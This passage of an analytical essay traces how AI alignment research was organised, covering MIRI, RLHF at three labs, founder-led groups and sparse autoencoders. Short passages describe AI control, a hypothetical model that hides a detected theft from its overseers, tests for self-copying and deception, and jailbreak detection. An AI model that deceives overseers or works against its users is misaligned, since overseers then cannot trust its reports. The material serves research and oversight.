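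MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, reduce feedback from outside, and leave it with less to show donors. It also expected that people elsewhere would be unable to build on its work and might spend time rediscovering it. Soares was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, because few of them seemed to want what MIRI was producing, but he called the loss of collaboration with those who did "a real cost". On balance, he expected MIRI's research to go significantly faster under the policy.

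The work did not progress fast enough. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI considered hosting several different approaches with some contact between them, similar to the loosely linked groups that did well in the simulations by Jonard and colleagues. By then it had started to scale back alignment research, and MIRI (2024) dates its turn towards governance and public awareness to 2023.

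Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. MIRI kept publishing some other work, including new mathematical frameworks for describing agents, but nobody can fairly compare that work with research that was kept secret. The feared loss of funding does not seem to have been decisive, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million by its December 2020 update and held no formal fundraiser that winter. If the policy did prevent a dangerous idea from spreading, outsiders could not know.

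Even in Zollman's sparse ring network, a good result eventually reaches everyone, so his work supports a policy like this less than it might seem to. MIRI's staff could read what others published but shared little of their new work. That kind of isolation can keep an unusual approach alive, but other people can learn from the attempt only if the group eventually shares its evidence.

In 2020 MIRI reported its conclusion without the research behind it. Someone who wanted to build an alternative to gradient descent in 2021 could learn that capable people had spent three years on the problem and lost hope, but not which designs had failed or whether a small change would have made one work. MIRI did better than the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model, which abandon a dead end without telling anyone, but a newcomer could still repeat much of the work.

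MIRI could have shared more without making everything public. Soares mentioned possibly sharing particular results with other closed research groups that took security seriously. Even a few outside readers could have pointed out mistakes, and after the project ended they could have judged which parts were safe to publish. This would have been closer to Zollman's sparse network and addressed some of MIRI's concern about speeding up AI.

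### OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind train assistants

While MIRI looked for an alternative to neural networks, the researchers behind the 2017 method began applying it to language models. OpenAI tried it on simple writing tasks in 2019 and on summaries in 2020. The training was only worthwhile if the models were good enough at language, and Ngo describes how this became an argument for making them larger. Amodei led the scaling of OpenAI's models up to GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed models that could discuss human values with people.

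The method spread as people changed jobs. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where in 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. Amodei, Brown and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic that year. In 2022 each of the three companies published an assistant trained on human feedback.

| | InstructGPT | Helpful and harmless assistant | Sparrow |
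|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepMind |
| Date | January 2022 | April 2022 | September 2022 |
| What people judged | They ranked several answers to the same request | They picked the more helpful of two replies and, in separate conversations, the more harmful | They picked the best reply, and also tried to make the model break one of 23 rules |
| Main difference | The model first learned to imitate answers that people had written | Anthropic updated the models about once a week with new comparisons | The model could search the web and show evidence for its claims |

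All three companies used the reward model from 2017, and their authors overlapped. Christiano and Leike worked on InstructGPT, Amodei and Brown worked on Anthropic's assistant, and Irving was the senior author of the Sparrow paper. Amanda Askell, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, co-wrote both companies' papers. The three companies therefore did not independently conclude that the same approach was best.

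Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and *What just happened?* is a very critical account of what alignment researchers did there. The papers confirm his outline, but he presents the engineering work on human feedback as something the three proposers turned to after their theoretical ideas, and the 2017 paper came before all three proposals. Irving and colleagues planned to use the same kind of reward model to predict how people would judge debates. So human feedback was a foundation for the proposals as well as the work that replaced them.

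Ngo also overestimates how much the reward model contributed to InstructGPT. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ngo assumes that this GPT-3 had already learned from answers written by people, which it had not, and so concludes that learning from comparisons made an enormous difference. When OpenAI compared models of the same size, people did prefer those that had also learned from comparisons, so he is right that this step helped, but it helped less than the headline result suggests.

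The companies learned the method as people moved between organizations, but each also had a commercial reason to use it. Companies may resist a high safety tax, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model much more pleasant to use. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that Sparrow's training would work, but Ngo quotes him as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

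Debate and amplification were less attractive. In 2018 their supporters could point only to a result on images of digits and some artificial puzzles. A company would have had to fund years of further work before learning whether either method would improve a product, while human feedback gave visible results within months. Researchers who wanted credit for their work would have had the same reason to prefer human feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of the convergence came from commercial rivalry and how much from ordinary scientific ambition.

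Repeating the method was useful up to a point. The three companies used different models, raters and instructions, and all of them produced assistants that people preferred to the original models. Few alignment agendas have been checked so thoroughly. Anthropic also found that training a model to be harmless could make it less helpful, and DeepMind found that people trying to make Sparrow break its rules still succeeded 8% of the time.

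All three companies relied on people to recognise the better answer, so none tested what happens when people can't. Sparrow's evidence made factual claims easier to check, but this falls far short of supervising work beyond human ability. The method also became ordinary practice in machine learning. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time many of the people using it were not working on alignment.

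## 2021 to 2025: company splits and the growth of founder-led groups

By 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were all training assistants on human feedback. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, had left OpenAI in January 2021 to work on a case the method could not handle, and set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit for theoretical research. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and people train it by checking its answers against a security camera. If a thief sticks a photograph of the diamond over the lens, people will reward the system for saying that the diamond is safe, even if it has detected the theft. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the theft. It published the problem in December 2021 and offered prizes for ideas, but none of the entries solved it.

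The larger group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic took existing research agendas with it, including human feedback and interpretability. Chris Olah had led the interpretability work at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic.

ARC soon divided as well. In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started a team at ARC to test whether new models could do dangerous things, such as copying themselves to other computers or acquiring money. This had little to do with ARC's theoretical work, and in late 2023 the team became a separate non-profit, METR. ARC and METR needed donors, but they did not compete with OpenAI for customers, so they could choose problems with no commercial use.

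In July 2023, OpenAI started a new alignment team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team gave itself four years to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then have many copies of that system do most of the work. In its best-known experiment, the team trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model and found that GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model.

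Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month to work on the same problems. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, said in 2026 that other teams at the company were doing some of Superalignment's research. If Leike was right about the priorities, commercial rivalry probably helped to end the team, but it also meant another company with large models was ready to hire him.

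### New organisations and new agendas

Redwood Research, which Buck Shlegeris and others started in 2021, took about two years to find its main agenda. It first tried to train a language model never to write about injuries, as practice for making systems reliable in the worst case, and then worked on interpretability. In 2023 it turned to AI control. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its users and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. For instance, a weaker model that people trust can check a stronger model's code and send the most suspicious parts to a person.

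Other founders began with an agenda or joined one that already existed:

| Organisation | Started | What it first worked on | New agenda, existing one or change of course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Human feedback and interpretability | Continued agendas from OpenAI |
| ARC | 2021 | Getting models to report what they know | New |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Reliability in the worst case, then interpretability | Changed course in 2023 to a new agenda, AI control |
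| Conjecture | 2022 | Interpretability and conceptual research | Changed course in 2023 to designing systems that reason in steps people can follow |
| METR | 2023, from a team at ARC | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Largely new |
| Superalignment (OpenAI) | 2023 | Supervising systems smarter than people | Extended scalable oversight; closed in 2024 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Interpretability and tests for deception | Joined existing agendas, then concentrated on the tests |
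| Timaeus | 2023 | How structure forms in a network during training, using a mathematical theory of learning | New |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Interpretability tools, as a business | Joined an existing agenda |

By the table's classification, five of the nine groups brought something new, though one could reasonably call Timaeus's work a branch of interpretability. Two of those five found their new approach only after changing direction. A funder who insisted on a novel plan in 2021 would have had no reason to choose Redwood.

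### How large the field became

Stephen McAleese counted 68 active technical AI safety organisations in 2025, with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff. He fitted curves to the data since 2010 and found that the number of organisations grew by 24% a year, doubling about every three years, while staff grew by 21% a year. About three-quarters of the organisations on his list started in 2021 or later, and most have ten people or fewer.

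The count has several weaknesses. It leaves out many academics who work on the same problems but don't belong to an AI safety organisation, and one reader suggested that it misses Chinese research institutes. It includes training programmes and shared offices, as well as work on security and forecasting that is not alignment research. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. McAleese seems to have used the same staff figure for an organisation in every year it existed, so the 21% growth rate mostly reflects new organisations and leaves out growth within older ones.

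The figures for companies are especially doubtful. McAleese's figure for OpenAI was 15 people, while Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety there. Using Kolter's number would raise the total for the field to about 800. But Kolter included people who write rules for the models' behaviour, build guardrails and investigate misuse, so his number is not a count of alignment researchers either.

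Later estimates leave the size of the field uncertain. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that more than a thousand people were working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI by 2025. This fits McAleese's total of 1,100, which includes policy and advocacy. It also says that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one small organisation, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If both figures used the same definition, BlueDot's former students would make up most of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

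The field clearly grew, but the number of organisations is a poor measure of how widely effort was spread across research topics. Of the 15 organisations that McAleese dates to 2024, six work on interpretability.

### When researchers move as a group

In the earlier example with ten researchers and two approaches, rivalry for credit led one person to leave the stronger approach, A, for the weaker one, B. Now suppose the ten belong to groups of four, three and three, and each group chooses one approach for all its members. The chances of success and the rules for credit stay the same.

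If all three groups work on A, each person can expect 5.8% of the credit. Each member of a group of three that moved to B could expect only 4.8%, and each member of the group of four only 4.2%. So every group stays on A, and the chance that at least one approach works is 58.3%. Researchers choosing individually did better, at 61.4%, because one person could move to B alone and not share the credit. In this example, organising researchers into groups makes credit rivalry less useful.

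Suppose that the founder of one group of three believes in B and will work on it whatever the others do. Seven people then work on A and three on B, as a planner would choose, and the chance of success rises to 63.9%. The other groups have no reason to follow, since they expect more credit on A. Each member of the committed group gives up about a sixth of the credit they could have had, so the founder needs either a motive besides credit or a funder who compensates for the loss.

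The founder may be wrong about B. If B is worthless, the seven researchers left on A have a 55.1% chance of success, 3.2 percentage points less than all ten would have had. If B is as good as the example assumes, the gain is 5.6 points. Assuming B is either that good or worthless, committing to it is worthwhile if there is at least a 37% chance that it is good. The loss grows quickly as more groups leave. If both groups of three commit to worthless approaches, the four people still on A have only a 45.6% chance.

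These calculations take people away from A, but a founder who recruits three people from outside the field leaves A's staff unchanged. Adding those three to the ten already on A raises the chance of success from 58.3% to 59.4%, while having them work on B raises it to 66.5%. In this example, a new organisation is therefore worth much more when it works on something different, and it does no harm to the search if its idea turns out to be worthless. These numbers leave out the money it spends and the time it takes from mentors.

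### The case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn, who had just co-founded Apollo, argued in 2023 for starting new alignment organisations. He thought that between two and twenty times as many people could do useful alignment work as existing organisations had room for. Most of the people left out would otherwise do something else, and some might join teams that make AI more powerful, so a new organisation that failed would waste little. He compared the field with the Manhattan Project, which involved 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which involved 400,000, and thought it might need to grow a thousandfold. He argued that a few existing organisations could not grow tenfold every two years.

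Hobbhahn said that founding an organisation had made him biased. He based his estimate of the gap on job applications and conversations with people who were hiring, and did not claim a proper method. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also weak, because many of its workers built and ran factories for a design that scientists had largely worked out, while alignment researchers still disagree about what to build.

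Some critics replied that the field lacked good agendas more than it lacked organisations. Hobbhahn answered that a new group could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work, then develop its own ideas later. Redwood's history gives this some support. But a group that repeats other people's work gives the field another check on a known method, not a new approach, and it may never move on to its own ideas. Hobbhahn's argument is therefore a stronger case for employing more researchers than for widening the choice of agendas.

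Experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers are also scarce. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that many potential mentors already had jobs at large companies. The shortage has probably worsened since. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff McAleese counted a year earlier. Existing organisations cannot employ them all, which supports Hobbhahn, but it is unclear who would supervise them in dozens of new ones.

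Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argued in 2025 that the field gives founders too little status compared with researchers and writers. He reported that mentor applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and participant applications 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. He thought talented people who could start organisations become researchers because research brings more prestige and often better pay. Kidd declared a conflict of interest, as a founder himself, and said that many of his claims had less evidence than he would like. The growth figures show that more people want to enter the field than it can absorb, but they don't show that low status keeps founders away, since a lack of money or experienced staff could have the same effect.

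Kidd was not worried that fast growth would lower research quality, because funders and advanced training programmes could keep their standards high. This is a good answer if those funders and programmes can recognise quality. Given how often the researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment disagreed, high standards might keep out unusual work as often as poor work.

A more serious danger is that an organisation founded for safety could speed up AI. OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had supported, became one of the leading developers, and Anthropic has followed a similar path. Hobbhahn thought a small organisation could do little harm this way because it could not afford to train a leading model. Most of the groups on McAleese's list could not afford to either, but companies can also use what small groups publish.

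### Refine and MATS

In 2022 Conjecture ran a programme called Refine to produce people with radically different agendas. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, believed that alignment needed many more approaches, because none of the existing ones looked sufficient. He thought there were too few partly because newcomers learned from established researchers and picked up their way of seeing the problem, which made it hard to imagine another. Others stayed away because they wrongly thought they needed to know machine learning, advanced mathematics or the whole alignment literature. Anyone who started alone got almost no feedback.

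Refine therefore had no specialist supervisors. Shimi chose five participants, looking for resourceful people who thought in unusual ways. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and what makes alignment hard, then ten weeks developing ideas, discussing them with Shimi and writing them up. He tried to find the strengths and flaws in each idea without steering it towards an existing agenda.

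Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* describes the results a few weeks after the programme ended. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before starting research. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 against the original aim. The participants had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

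Shimi mostly blamed the way he had run it. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for people already interested in AI risk or effective altruism, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He thought someone doing this work had to want to start immediately, tolerate the insecurity of independent research, generate ideas and learn from mistakes, and each participant fell short on at least one of these. He also wished he had made them look for holes in their own ideas earlier. He decided not to run a second round, and came to doubt the programme's aim, because he thought training people to find new directions left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else.

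Five people over three months is too small a trial to show whether a programme like Refine could work, and Shimi judged the participants very early. In 2023 one of them, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, helped to found Timaeus, and another, Tamsin Leake, started Orthogonal, a small group working on agent foundations. Timaeus's agenda was new enough that Shimi might have counted one success out of five if he had judged a year later. It would be hard to credit Refine, though, because some participants were already working on alignment when they joined.

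MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, trains people in almost the opposite way. Each participant works with a mentor, usually on a project within the mentor's agenda, and also attends seminars and workshops. This solves the feedback problem, but newcomers join agendas roughly in proportion to the number of mentors available in each, so none join an agenda that has no established researchers. Shimi had criticised the programme for this before Refine started.

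MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations. Nobody knows how many would have done so anyway, since applicants are already keen and the selection is strict. But former participants include founders of Apollo and Timaeus, so learning an established agenda first does not stop people from starting another. Refine, by contrast, tried to protect newcomers from existing ideas for three months. But people may be more likely to find a new agenda after working on an old one long enough to see what is wrong with it.

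Some people in the field also reject Refine's premise. One argued in a discussion of MATS's curriculum that, with so little time and so few people, the best number of conceptual approaches was probably five to seven or even fewer. This could be right if each approach needs a minimum number of people to make progress.

### What happens when a leading scientist disappears

Founders can keep an unpopular agenda alive, but they may also discourage others from entering it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used an algorithm that compares the content of papers to find the narrow subfields each scientist had worked in, then compared those subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had not died.

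After a scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase was large enough to offset the decline. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

Most of the new work came from people who were new or nearly new to the subfield, though usually not to science. They worked on its central problems but drew more on research from outside it, and they generally added to the older work without overturning it. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used formal power to keep others out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that reviewed government grants, and another three had edited journals. Non-collaborators increased their output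 by about 13% if the scientist's citations were above the median for the group, and by about 4% if they were below it. Outsiders may have preferred not to challenge somebody so accomplished. There was also some evidence that fewer people entered close-knit subfields, where the remaining collaborators could still limit access.

The comparison between similar subfields is fairly convincing evidence that the deaths caused the change, and the results were similar when the scientist died suddenly. It does not show that science as a whole gained, because the newcomers may have left other work to enter these subfields. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. The life sciences have many thousands of researchers who can move into a subfield, while a small alignment agenda may have almost none. When MIRI wound down its research, agent foundations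 lost its largest group. The three other organisations that McAleese lists under that agenda have eight people in total.

A founder's departure may therefore do more harm in alignment than it did in the life sciences, because collaborators would produce less and no newcomers would make up for it. While a founder is still active, the risk is that other people leave the subject to them. Funders could reduce this risk by paying outsiders to work on the founder's problem with different methods, which would also make it easier to tell whether the problem was too hard or the founder's approach was wrong.

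### Whether small teams have newer ideas

Supporters of founder-led groups often argue that small teams are more original. The best-known evidence comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, who analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They reasoned that when a paper opens a new direction, later work will cite it without citing the research it built on. If it develops existing ideas, later work will cite both. They gave each paper a disruption score

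D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only this paper, nⱼ the number that cite both this paper and something on its reference list, and nₖ the number that cite only something on the list. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Of papers with one author, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. As teams grew from one member to fifty, average disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Larger teams received slightly more citations, but they built on recent and popular work, while small teams more often used older and less familiar ideas. Evans concludes in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* (2019) that funders should support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and expect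 most of them to fail.

Even if this is right, it may not apply to alignment. Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern, perhaps because researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. The number of authors on a paper is also a poor measure of an organisation's size, since a paper can have two authors from Google DeepMind or a dozen from small groups.

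The score itself is also in serious dispute. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper will cite something on it, which tends to lower the score for reasons unrelated to originality. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers to make list lengths similar across team sizes, disruption rose with team size.

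Huang and Xie then proposed a score that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also separated prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones far better than the original score, which did worse than chance on two of six lists. They do not claim that adding people makes a team more original, since large teams may have better equipment or choose different topics.

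However, their score may partly measure fame. For example, suppose one paper has 1,000 citations and another has 10, and each is compared with a reference that 100 other papers cite without citing the paper. If nine in ten of each paper's citing papers ignore the reference, the first paper scores 0.73 and the second 0.07, although later researchers treated them the same way. Celebrated papers have many citations, and larger teams tend to get slightly more, so the new score could favour both without measuring disruption any better.

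Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had already defended the original finding, that small teams are more disruptive, against earlier critics who also took the length of reference lists into account. Those critics counted only citations from a paper's first five years. Lin and colleagues also found larger teams more disruptive over five years, but small teams were more disruptive when they counted ten years or more. They think work by small teams takes longer to attract attention. Counting citations for longer does not resolve Huang and Xie's later criticism, because the reversal they found after deleting references held for every period from two years to thirty. Since the two sides correct for reference lists in different ways and get opposite answers, this evidence is not a sound basis for a funder to choose between large and small alignment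 groups.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the original study, found that among papers acknowledging money from large government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. This finding matters more for founder-led groups, though it also relies on the disputed score. Wu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a team may write a cautious proposal to please reviewers and then feel bound to carry it out. That is plausible whatever the score measures. Most founder-led alignment groups also depend on grants. If funders hold a group like Redwood to its original plan, it cannot change course when it finds a better idea.

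## 2023 to 2026: sparse autoencoders, a case of simultaneous discovery and crowding

Much of the interpretability research of 2024 concerned one technique, the sparse autoencoder. Two teams had published papers on it within weeks of each other in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took it up the following year. In 2025 DeepMind's team reported disappointing results and moved to other work. This is only one case, and people study it partly because the results were disappointing, but it is recent and well documented enough to compare with the models.

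### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know which concepts these numbers represent, but a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts.

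A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the network takes the activations x and calculates how strongly each feature is active:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of M is one feature, scaled to length 1. The network then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Mᵀc. Nobody tells it what the features should be. It learns M and b by reducing the loss

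‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

where the first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises active features, and α sets the balance between them.

Suppose there are only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4, and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4. The third can do it alone with a strength of 5. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Reducing its strength from 5 to 4.95 lowers the loss to 0.4975, so the penalty also tends to make feature strengths too low.

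Someone still has to work out what each feature means. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a feature from passages that activated it, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Among the first five features in one layer, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. In the early layers, the features were on average much easier to interpret than neurons, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

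### From a toy experiment to two papers

Researchers had used similar methods on representations of single words for years, and one group applied them to a modern language model in 2021. In 2022 Anthropic published a study of superposition in toy models and suggested three ways to deal with it, one of which was to learn a dictionary of features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tried this in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, and were slightly surprised that a very simple autoencoder recovered those features. Their results on a small language model were unclear, but they published anyway so that others could start building on the work. They thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders, for his comments.

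Conjecture's code was proprietary, so *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* rebuilt the experiment and released new code, with some help from Sharkey. The post also mentions replications by Bricken and another researcher, Adam Shai, and describes plans to try small language models next and score the features automatically. Cunningham and colleagues reported work of this kind in September 2023. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, was a co-author, along with researchers from the training programme MATS and the open research group EleutherAI. Anthropic published its paper on 4 October.

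The two discoveries were therefore simultaneous but not independent, since both teams started from Anthropic's account of superposition and knew Conjecture's results. Cunningham's team studied several layers of existing small models, while Anthropic's team studied a single-layer model in much greater detail, using eight billion sets of activations. Anthropic's team also trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This added evidence that the features were more than accidents of one training run.

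Credit rivalry may have contributed to this speed, but the evidence is better that openness did. Conjecture shared an unfinished result, and two substantial papers had appeared by the following autumn. Heesen's theorem predicts that even selfish researchers would publish such a step, but might withhold the code because sharing it earns little credit. Conjecture's researchers said they wanted to speed up the field. Either motive would have led them to publish, so their behaviour does not show which mattered more. None of the papers mentions a race, but few papers would even if there had been one.

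### Who received the credit

Outside the field, Anthropic got most of the attention. Four days after its paper appeared, the software developer Willison (2023) wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that Anthropic seemed to have made "a major breakthrough". Willison did not mention the other team. Bricken and colleagues, however, described Cunningham's work as a parallel investigation and wrote that Sharkey's group deserved credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

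Later researchers tend to cite both 2023 papers but not Sharkey's 2022 report. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) credits both papers with establishing the method for language models and names a 2018 study of sentences as a precedent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also cites both, but traces sparse autoencoders themselves to work from 2011. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites all three.

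Specialists can get the history wrong. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by the interpretability researcher agarriga, places Cunningham's team at Conjecture, although the team's paper lists no one from there. The conference version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), lists Robert Huben first, but Lamsiyah and colleagues cite it under Cunningham's name.

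These few accounts suggest that Anthropic lost little credit among specialists by publishing a few weeks later, though a count of citations across the field would be better evidence. This fits Stein's finding that the penalty for coming second is mild. The people who published the first toy result lost more, perhaps because it was unfinished. If this is typical, researchers have less reason to share early than they do in Heesen's model, which gives full credit for every published step.

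### The rush of 2024

By April 2024, DeepMind's interpretability team was working mainly on sparse autoencoders. The team's two goals, according to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), were to apply them to larger models and to understand the method better. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of its assistant Claude, then amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model talk about the bridge constantly. OpenAI extracted features from GPT-4. DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its open Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone browse their features.

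With these tools, a student could begin a project without paying to train an autoencoder. According to agarriga, much of the excitement came from Neel Nanda, the head of DeepMind's team, who was mentoring many young researchers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that 10 to 50 people worked full time on the method. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put the number at 50 to 100 and listed 44 publications. These ranges are so wide that the number of researchers could have stayed the same or grown tenfold. For comparison, the 2025 review estimated that 20 to 40 people were trying to extract knowledge that models have but do not reveal, and listed nine publications.

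Many projects tried to improve the autoencoder itself. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed the understated strengths by calculating separately which features are active and how strongly. A design from OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept a fixed number of features for each input. BatchTopK instead fixed the total across many inputs, so that complicated inputs could use more features. It rebuilt activations better than OpenAI's design, but according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, its inventors got mixed results when they compared it with DeepMind's JumpReLU design.

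These teams mostly scored their designs the same way, by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. A good score does not prove that an autoencoder has found a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. In one artificial test with 128 known features, OpenAI's design recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 active at a time and only 23.4% when it kept 50.

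Some repetition was clearly useful. The replication of Conjecture's experiment gave everyone code they could run, and Anthropic's comparison of two models could have shown that the features were accidental. Another design that scored slightly better on the usual metric was less useful, because it would hardly have changed anyone's view of whether the method could make AI safer. By this standard, the field did plenty to improve autoencoders but too little to check what they were good for.

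### Tests against simpler methods

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of detecting a property from a model's activations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The usual method is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. The autoencoders' features did not consistently beat these baselines, even under difficult conditions where the team had expected them to help. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, two of the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline, and that "we really wanted SAEs to win". The team also noted in the paper that others had published few negative results by then.

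Two studies from January had raised other doubts. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered models towards a chosen topic better than sparse autoencoders did. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported broadly similar quality scores for trained and randomly initialized models. A randomly initialized model has learned nothing about language, so these scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found learned concepts.

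In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published the result that changed opinion most. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised a request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. They thought a few meaningful features might work better on new kinds of disguise than a linear probe, which could pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

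They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources with different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They measured the chance that a detector would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one:

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
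|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| One feature | Much worse than the linear probe | Worse, though the best feature sometimes came close |
| Several features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Some of the loss came from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations. A linear probe on that copy scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activations for new kinds of prompt, but only 0.002 lower for familiar ones.

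The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because Smith and colleagues had used them to help clean the data. One autoencoder feature that separated the two classes detected question marks. Only the harmless prompts had included questions, and a linear probe might have learned to rely on that. Smith and colleagues fixed the problem before running the test. They thought they could have found it without the autoencoders, as Kantamneni's team had in similar cases.

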